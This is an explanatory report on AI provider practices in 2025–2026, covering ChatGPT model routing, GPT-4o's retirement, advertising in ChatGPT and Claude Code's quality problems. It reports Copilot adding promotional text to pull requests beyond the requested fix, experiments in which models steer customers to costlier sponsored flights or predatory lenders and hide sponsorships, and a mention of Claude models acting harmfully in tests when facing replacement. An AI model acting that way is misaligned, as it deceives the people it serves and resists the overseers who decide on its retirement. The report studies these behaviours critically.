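When GPT-5 launched, many users assumed that OpenAI was saving money by sending them to weaker models. A fault caused at least part of what they noticed. Altman said on 8 August that the router, which chose the model for each request, had broken for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users could not tell whether they were seeing a fault or cost-cutting, because ChatGPT did not show which model had answered. Altman promised that it would, and on 12 August OpenAI let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

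Four months later OpenAI partly withdrew the router. From 11 December, people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI said this would "maximize choice". The headline of Gizmodo's article, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, attributes the change to cost-cutting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, cites a source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

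All these explanations can be true, since a quick answer is cheaper and many people prefer it. But free users with a hard question now had to recognise that it was hard and find the right setting. Before the router existed, fewer than one in a hundred had done so on a given day. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic routing.

### Routing people in distress

OpenAI also used the router for safety. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to his death. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The post does not mention the lawsuit and describes the work as already under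 way, so the timing suggests only that the lawsuit made the work more urgent.

OpenAI did not give a start date. In late September subscribers noticed that GPT-4o's answers sometimes changed character mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing the system and that the switch could happen when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025), a category far broader than acute distress. The router judged each message separately, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

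This fell short of what Altman had promised in August, because people had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it. It was also a silent update at first by Abraham and Bucknall's standard, because OpenAI had announced a plan but given no date.

The argument for routing is that a person in crisis may be badly placed to choose a model, and that GPT-4o was a poor choice. OpenAI had acknowledged in early August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reports that more than 170 mental health clinicians helped with the October retraining of GPT-5 Instant, which then took over the routed messages. The 80% figure describes the new model's answers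 and doesn't show how often the router picked out messages from people who were not in distress.

OpenAI also had a legal reason to act. On 6 November seven more lawsuits accused it of releasing GPT-4o without adequate safeguards, and four of them concerned suicides. Its defence would have been harder if it had known of the danger and kept letting GPT-4o answer people in crisis. Saving money is a less likely motive, at least at the start, because OpenAI was replacing quick answers with slower and more expensive ones.

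Subscribers objected that they were paying for a choice of model and not getting it. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theatre". Others compared the switching, which they could not turn off, to watching television with parental controls on and no children in the house. Some also reported being switched to another model when they raised legally complex topics, which would be hard to justify as crisis care.

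An opt-out for adults would have answered the objection, but it would have removed the protection from many of the people who needed it. Three of the four people whose suicides led to the November lawsuits were adults, and someone attached to GPT-4o would probably have been among the first to opt out. A visible notice on each switched answer would have been a better compromise, because subscribers would have known about the switch and the safer model would still have replied.

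The December change had less effect on this protection than The Decoder suggests by describing it as the removal of a safety feature for free users. Since October, the router had been sending free users' distressed messages to GPT-5 Instant, and after the change they got that model's successor for all messages. OpenAI said the successor scored better on safety tests.

### One user in a thousand

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Its main reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and the support for creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

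In September 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and a tenth of a per cent of 700 million is 700,000. OpenAI did not say which total its percentage was based on. If it was daily users, and half of the weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day, the figure would be 350,000. Both figures leave out people who used GPT-4o every few days.

The 0.1% figure also understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because the total includes free users, who lost access in August. If one in twenty users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Even paying users had to select the older model in place of the default, and the safety router sometimes overrode their choice.

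Still, the fact that 98% of paying users chose other models is a reasonable argument for retiring GPT-4o. Keeping old models running is expensive, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models kept running.

In its announcement, OpenAI presented the decision as a matter of usage and product quality. Safety may also have been a reason, though OpenAI did not give it as one. The company had already told users that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. In November a member of its technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, according to Wu, but one employee's post is weak evidence of company policy. Retiring the model also ended OpenAI's exposure to new claims about what GPT-4o wrote in ChatGPT.

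Businesses and universities could use GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers tailor to particular jobs), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but not the version people had been talking to in ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered that version under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which it removed on 17 February. In March 2025, it had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a fixed, dated snapshot. Wu found that it never released one, so campaigners willing to pay for the API and set up the software could get nothing newer than the November 2024 snapshot.

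### What people said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest. Lai collected every public English-language post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, excluding adverts and duplicates, for a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts, agreed on ten categories, and marked each post with every category that applied. Their agreement was high, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

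About 13% of the posts (192) described a practical dependence on GPT-4o, and about 27% (402) described an emotional attachment. Ninety-three posts described both. One person had used the model as a "partner in my creative business" and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another talked to a character they had named Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

Of the 501 posts that mentioned either kind of loss, 62% were only about attachment, 20% were only about practical matters and 19% were about both. Nearly half of the posts with a practical complaint therefore also expressed attachment, so it is hard to divide the protesters into people who missed a useful tool and people who were grieving. For many people, the campaign seems to have been both a grief reaction and a rational response to lost capability. This counts against the suggestion in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026),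 a comparison of successive GPT models, that it was a grief reaction and "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

Lai then asked why private disappointment had turned into a campaign about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and scored each post from 0 (no such phrases) to 3 (coercive words such as "forced"). It also searched for two kinds of protest: demands about rights, consent or a say in decisions, and expressions of grief or betrayal.

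| Posts | Number | Made a demand about rights | Expressed grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no mention of lost choice (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit mention of lost choice (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive language (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts scoring 2 or 3 were about twice as likely as the rest to make a demand about rights (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.0). They were not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that the forced removal of choice was a key catalyst for the protest.

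The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 31 posts with coercive language, 16 of which made a demand about rights. The figures count posts, not people, so a few prolific campaigners could account for much of the difference. Writing that a company "forced" a change is also close to complaining about rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same attitude. The experiments with companion users are better evidence that choice matters, because the researchers varied whether users had a choice. The option to go back reduced grief but did not remove it.

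Wu's study is much larger and covers the final retirement. It analyses 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around the retirement in February. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to categorise the posts. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, and only 11% personalised help or a shared working history. The proportions depend on how Wu defined the categories, but Wu and Lai both found more about relationships than about work.

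Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. This share doesn't measure how many people moved, because someone who had happily switched to Claude or Gemini had little reason to keep posting #keep4o.

The same problem affects every conclusion in these studies about users in general. The hashtag selects X users who wanted the model back and were willing to say so in public. It leaves out people who preferred GPT-5, didn't notice the change, or lost a useful tool and quietly rebuilt their routine. Free users could post, but the August restoration excluded them, and neither study separates them from subscribers. People harmed by GPT-4o are also unlikely to appear. Wu's 6,270 accounts equal less than 1% of the 700,000 people who may have been choosing GPT-4o each day in January.

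*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English reactions in the days after the August removal, found that they differed greatly. Some groups quickly expressed loss, while others mixed protest with irony and humour. Lai's sample of English posts therefore can't represent reactions in both languages. The studies do show that thousands of people protested, and that their reasons went beyond missing a friend.

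### How much notice providers give

OpenAI's minimum notice periods of several months apply to models in the API. The release notes and announcements show that notice in ChatGPT has varied widely.

| Model withdrawn from ChatGPT | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 3 months |
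| GPT-4o, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

Altman had specifically promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o, but it got the least notice of the four later withdrawals. People had known since August that it might be removed, but they had no date to plan around until the end of January. Platformer had recommended at least several months' notice, except where a model threatened catastrophic harm. *The GPT-4o Shock* also favours gradual changes, with a clear timetable and a short period in which both the old and new models are available.

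On 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 models that Anthropic had switched off. In November, Anthropic published its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, in which it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as it exists. OpenAI made no such promise in its announcement about GPT-4o.

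Users' attachment to models is only one of Anthropic's reasons for retiring them more gently. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved harmfully when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make this less likely. It also thinks models might have interests of their own, though it calls this very speculative. It therefore interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences the model expresses, but does not commit to acting on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview included a request for more support for people who valued a particular model, and Anthropic then published a page of advice on switching.

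Storing a model's weights does not let users keep talking to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but wrote that much remained to be done on access. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, after six months' notice, but kept it in its chat app for all paying subscribers and offered it to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. This is close to what the #keep4o campaign wanted from OpenAI. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and staff were fond of it, and has not committed to doing the same for every other model.

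## Advertising in ChatGPT and assistants that favour a sponsor

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, four days before it removed GPT-4o from the app. A provider can put an ad beside an answer without changing the answer, let a sponsor influence the answer itself, or use its assistant to promote its own products. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) gives an example of sponsor influence in which someone asks for the best running shoes under $100, and a new shoe company pays to have its product discussed among the established brands. People can recognise and skip an ad beside an answer, but a paid recommendation inside the answer looks the same as honest advice.

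### Suggestions that users took for ads

ChatGPT's users were complaining about ads two months before OpenAI introduced any. In autumn 2025 OpenAI had let other companies, such as Booking.com and Canva, offer apps inside ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT suggested these apps when they seemed relevant, but often they weren't. One user was chatting with ChatGPT about Elon Musk's appearance on a podcast when it suggested installing an app from the exercise company Peloton. People on the $200-a-month Pro plan were among the angriest. TechSpot reported that Daniel McAuley of OpenAI replied on 1 December that the Peloton suggestion was not an ad because there was "no financial component".

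Soon afterwards a Plus subscriber asked about BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, and got a link to shop at the retailer Target. Gizmodo noted that Target had announced weeks earlier that it would connect its online store to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, admitted on 5 December that the company "fell short" and said it had turned the suggestions off. TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* quotes Nick Turley as saying that there were no live tests and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads".

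If nobody paid for the suggestions, they weren't ads in the usual sense. But OpenAI had a business reason to send people to its partners' apps, and users couldn't tell from the screen whether money was involved.

### How ads in ChatGPT work

Six weeks later, on 16 January, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would show real ads on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on Plus, Pro or business plans. Testing began in February with logged-in American adults. Each ad appears below an answer, visually separate from it and labelled as sponsored. Someone who asks for recipe ideas, for example, might see an ad for a grocery delivery service.

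OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out limits on advertising. ChatGPT shows no ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. OpenAI chooses ads to suit the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and memories. Users can turn personalisation off. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

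Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and the loss of tools such as image generation. Go subscribers can't avoid ads without moving down to the free plan or up to a more expensive one. OpenAI had been selling Go outside the United States since August 2025, so some subscribers had signed up before the plan had ads.

When several ads fit a conversation, OpenAI uses what it calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. In a standard auction of this type, the seller multiplies each bid by a score for relevance. Suppose a hotel chain bids $5 and its ad scores 0.4 for relevance, while a small guest house bids $4 and scores 0.6:

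hotel chain = 5 × 0.4 = 2.0

guest house = 4 × 0.6 = 2.4

The guest house wins with the lower bid. It pays 2.0 ÷ 0.6, or about $3.33 per click, which is just enough to match the hotel chain's total. OpenAI's exact formula may differ, but because it earns money only when users click, it has a reason to weight bids by relevance and show ads that suit the conversation.

OpenAI loosened some of its original limits within months. In February, it wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would show the most relevant ad first, and it didn't mention bids. By October, its help page listed bids among the factors it uses to choose ads. OpenAI had also initially kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics", but by October it accepted some advertisers from regulated fields such as health and finance, while still keeping ads away from sensitive conversations. It had also extended ads to people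 who weren't logged in and was testing them on the screen users see while ChatGPT makes an image.

ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations, puts ad revenue at a reported annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on 31 August that the rate was $1 billion. By October it was showing ads in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

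In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualised rate of ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) explains that an annualised rate converts recent revenue into a 12-month figure, so the December figure is based on a shopping peak that may not last. Advertisers' results are less clear. OpenAI mentions an online shop that made three times what it spent on ads, but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that several ad agencies had complained of poor results days before the August announcement.

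### Whether ads change the answers

OpenAI's central promise is "answer independence". It says ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't shape, rank or alter answers. By default, the model has no access to the ad below its reply. A user who wants to discuss an ad can select "Ask ChatGPT", which shares the ad with the model. OpenAI says the advertiser has no influence over that conversation either.

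This is a clear commitment, and secretly breaking it would be a serious risk for OpenAI, because its many employees and lawsuits could expose the breach. But outsiders can't inspect the systems to check. OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". That is weak evidence that the answers are unbiased, because people would keep trusting a biased answer if they didn't notice the bias.

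Because users can turn ads off, researchers could partly check whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers. They could open many free accounts, turn ads off on half of them, ask all of them the same shopping questions and compare how often each brand appears. A consistent difference could be due to the ads, or only to accounts without ads having fewer tools. The test would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

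Ads could also affect answers without favouring any advertiser. OpenAI can show more ads if people send more messages, which gives it a stronger motive to increase engagement, the same motive critics blamed for GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but that doesn't rule out other targets with a similar effect, such as the number of daily users.

The separation between ads and answers may also become harder to see. In August OpenAI wrote that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users in ChatGPT. A native ad resembles the material around it. OpenAI repeated in the same announcement that ads are always labelled and separate, so the phrase may refer to something like a chat that the user chooses to open with a shop.

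### Copilot's tips in other people's work

GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. In March 2026 a colleague of the software developer Zach Manson asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request, a proposed change to a program that other developers review before accepting. Copilot corrected the typo and also added a sentence to the pull request's description recommending that people start Copilot tasks from Raycast, a search tool for Mac and Windows.

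Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that a search found the same sentence in more than 11,000 pull requests. Neowin counted at least 1.5 million when it included other tips, according to ITdaily's *GitHub removes hidden ads from Copilot*. Most of the tips promoted Copilot's features or its connections to other Microsoft products.

GitHub confirmed what had happened and stopped it within hours of the story spreading, but its explanations differed in tone. Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president, wrote on X that the behaviour had become "icky" and that the company had disabled product tips entirely. The next day he told Windows Central that a "programming logic issue" had made a tip appear in the wrong place, and that GitHub had no plans for advertising. Both accounts can be true if GitHub wrote the tips on purpose and a fault put them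 into pull requests. The hidden text around the tips included the words "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS", which supports the idea that GitHub wrote them on purpose.

Raycast denied having any marketing deal with Microsoft, according to Notebookcheck. On that evidence, the tips were promotion of GitHub's own product, not paid advertising. But the line Manson saw was in one respect worse than an ad under a ChatGPT answer, because Copilot had put it in a description someone else had written, where colleagues could mistake it for the writer's own recommendation. Manson said he hadn't known Copilot could edit other people's text, TechSpot reported.

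AI companies commonly promote their own products in milder ways. *Advertising in AI systems* noted in 2025 that they already advertised their premium plans prominently inside their products. In ChatGPT, a free user who has turned ads off and reaches the message limit may now see a banner offering a paid plan or a return to the version with ads.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

OpenAI denies that sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers, and the Copilot tips were text added to a document, not biased advice. The best evidence about answers that favour a sponsor comes from experiments in which researchers themselves gave the models their instructions.

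In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company. They wrote a system prompt suggesting that each model prioritise flights from certain airlines, which paid the company a commission. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias for or against an airline wouldn't affect the results.

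Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Customers who seemed wealthy got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor.

The researchers also varied the commission and the customer's wealth, to see which mattered more to the models. They fitted this equation to the choices:

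log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. The number α represents the model's general tendency to favour sponsors, β its sensitivity to the customer's extra cost, and γ its sensitivity to the company's income. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but the effect of the commission was inconsistent. They seem to have favoured sponsors mainly because the prompt asked them to, rather than because they had worked out what was most profitable. Even when customers could afford only the cheap ticket, the models recommended the expensive one in 21% of trials.

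A travel company may legitimately promote its partners, and a model that follows a mild instruction to do so hasn't malfunctioned, but the models' omissions are harder to defend. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. On average, models that mentioned the alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the alternative's price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

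Models that protected customers in one way did not always protect them in another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. Another model, GPT-4o, judged these answers, so the exact percentages depend on how it classified them. Hiding a sponsorship could break American rules against deceptive advertising, which cover rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments.

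Some sponsors would harm the customer. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71% of trials when the lender was a sponsor and the customer's request was relevant. Telling models to put customers first helped with many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when given such an instruction. A company would therefore have to test the instruction before relying on it.

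Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the work on ten open models and two of OpenAI's, and found that sponsored recommendations fell sharply when users added a request of about thirty tokens. The most effective wording cut the rate to zero in OpenAI's models and by a factor of 47, on average, in the open ones. This works only for people who suspect a bias or habitually ask for comparisons.

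A sponsored assistant could remain nearly as capable on other tasks, so poor answers are unlikely to alert anyone else to the sponsorship. *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 study, modified ChatGPT to work ads into its replies, and ChatGPT's scores on certain standard tests fell by only about 2%.

### Whether shoppers notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones.

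| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

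Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting these books first had little effect, while the chatbot's arguments had a large one. Only 22% of people in the openly persuasive group noticed any bias, although four-fifths of the products those people then named were sponsored.

Participants who saw the labels also knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and most still chose one of those books. Salvi and colleagues found no significant reduction in sponsored choices, but their sample was too small to rule out a useful one. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the warning and labels may have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points or not at all.

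These results suggest that OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers protects users more than its promise to label ads does. If OpenAI kept the labels but let the model promote sponsors in its answers, many people would probably follow the advice.

The participants lost little trust. They rated the chatbots above the search page for overall experience. When they could exchange their book for a dollar, those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by one point among people who had used the search page. However, little was at stake in choosing a free e-book, and the promoted books were no worse than the rest because sponsorship was assigned at random. People might react more strongly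 on learning that a chatbot had steered them to an expensive flight or a bad loan.

### Anthropic's campaign and Google's position

Anthropic promoted Claude by drawing attention to OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. On 4 February, days before the Super Bowl, it promised that "Claude will remain ad-free". Its Super Bowl campaign made fun of chatbots with ads. Sam Altman called the commercials "funny" but "so clearly dishonest", LexisNexis reports.

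Altman had a point if viewers concluded that ChatGPT would put ads in its advice, because OpenAI had ruled that out three weeks earlier. The two companies' written policies are closer than the campaign implied. Anthropic promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and no unrequested product placements from other companies. OpenAI's rules also prohibited advertisers from influencing answers, so the clearest difference is that OpenAI allows ads beside them. Anthropic's wording covers only third parties, so the company could still have Claude recommend Anthropic's own products.

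Google already had ads in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, and extended them to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. But it twice denied having plans for ads in its chatbot, Gemini. In December, an executive disputed a report that advertisers had been told to expect them in 2026, and the company had issued another denial by the time OpenAI's test began, according to Search Engine Journal. Google could wait because it already earned money from search ads.

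### Paying for free access

OpenAI defends ads mainly by arguing that they let more people use good models without paying. It says that running the free and Go plans requires "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment", and that ads allow it to offer higher limits. Salvi and colleagues recall that some companies now experimenting with ads had previously called them "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

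Ads could plausibly cover much of what an occasional ChatGPT user costs OpenAI, but not heavy use or long reasoning. In August OpenAI had more than 1 billion weekly users, so ad revenue of $3 billion a year would be about $3 per user. At GPT-5's launch price for developers, a 300-token answer costs 0.3 cents, so $3 would buy about 1,000 answers a year, or 19 a week. This is a rough estimate. OpenAI's actual cost is different because the developer price may include a profit and leaves out the cost of processing the question, and newer models have different prices.

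Ad-supported access helps people who can't spend $8 a month, and the option to turn ads off in exchange for lower limits makes the trade unusually clear. The case for ads is weaker on the Go plan, whose subscribers already pay. OpenAI also hasn't tied its ad income to free access, so it could spend the money on raising the free plan's limits or on training its next model, and free users would see the same ads either way.

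## Claude Code's lower default effort in spring 2026

A provider can spend less on paying users by having the model do less work on each request. In spring 2026, many users suspected Anthropic of doing this in Claude Code, its coding assistant, which reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms. In its 23 April post-mortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, not to the model or the API.

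### Less reasoning by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Anthropic wrote that in its own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and avoided the longest delays. The company did not publish figures for the drop in intelligence.

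The effort setting affects not only how much Claude reasons but also how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user, as Hallie (2026) explains for Anthropic in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. On short tasks this may not matter. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model 18 times on small coding and maths tasks at low, medium and high effort. It got full marks every time, and high effort took between a third and a half longer than low. Saxton warns that the test doesn't show how effort affects long, hard work, which is what the developers who complained loudest about Claude Code were doing.

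Anthropic announced the lower default effort for Max and Team subscribers in its release notes of 4 March, with a version number, and Claude Code showed users a message about it. By Abraham and Bucknall's definition, this was not a silent update. AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut* wrongly claims that Anthropic told no one at the time. Some people still missed the change. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they learned of it only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day as a result. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been happy with it or never connected the setting with worse answers.

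The post-mortem dates the reversal to 7 April. According to its changelog, however, Anthropic restored high effort that day only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay through the API or a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it back for the 4.6 models on 22 April, in a version whose release notes list the change among some two dozen others. A Max subscriber who kept the default therefore had medium effort for seven weeks, not five. According to Anthropic, all three problems had been resolved by 20 April, two days before the change for Pro and Max subscribers.

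### Reasoning lost after a break

Each time Claude Code calls the model, it sends the whole conversation again, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy so that the model doesn't have to process everything again, and deletes that copy after a period of inactivity. Someone who returns to an old session after that has to wait while the model reprocesses the conversation, which also counts against their usage limit. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce the wait and the usage by clearing the old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour.

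Because of a bug, the clearing happened again on every later turn, so Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it lost even the reasoning behind its current step. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out unusually fast.

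Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April but did not quantify the harm. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions that had been left idle, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the fault in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The changelog for the repaired version lists dozens of fixes but not this one, so users learned of the bug and the fix on 23 April.

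Some users would have lost context they wanted even if the change had worked as planned. In a Hacker News discussion of the post-mortem, one user objected that they often left sessions for hours or days and expected to resume them with the full context.

### A limit on words

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write at length. This helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline.

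After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, the line that set length limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after adding it. The 3% drop is the only loss of quality that the post-mortem quantifies. Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, so customers can't tell what such a drop would mean for their own code.

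### Why separate faults looked like one decline

The changes began and ended on different dates and affected different people.

| Change | In effect | Who could notice | Loss Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut to medium | 4 March to 7 April, or to 22 April for Pro and Max subscribers | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 who kept the default | "Slightly lower intelligence" |
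| Old reasoning cleared repeatedly | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after an hour or more | No figure |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 3% on one evaluation |

A developer who had set effort to high and finished every session in one sitting would have noticed no problem until 16 April. A Max subscriber who kept the default and reopened the previous day's session on 30 March would have run into two faults at once. When users compared their experiences online, some described a lazy model, some described a forgetful one, and others saw nothing wrong. The simplest explanation that seemed to fit all the reports was that Claude itself was getting worse erratically.

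Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Outsiders who ran statistical tests on the API would also have found nothing, because the faults weren't in the API. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions the theory that people had simply become used to a tool that once amazed them. Willison, who had favoured that kind of explanation for the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023, wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

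### One engineering team's logs

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). She wrote on Claude Code's GitHub page that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". According to vibecodehq, a site about AI coding, her 2 April post drew more than 2,200 reactions within days.

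Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes the team's logs from 30 January to 1 April, which cover 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool uses. Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik published it under his GitHub name.

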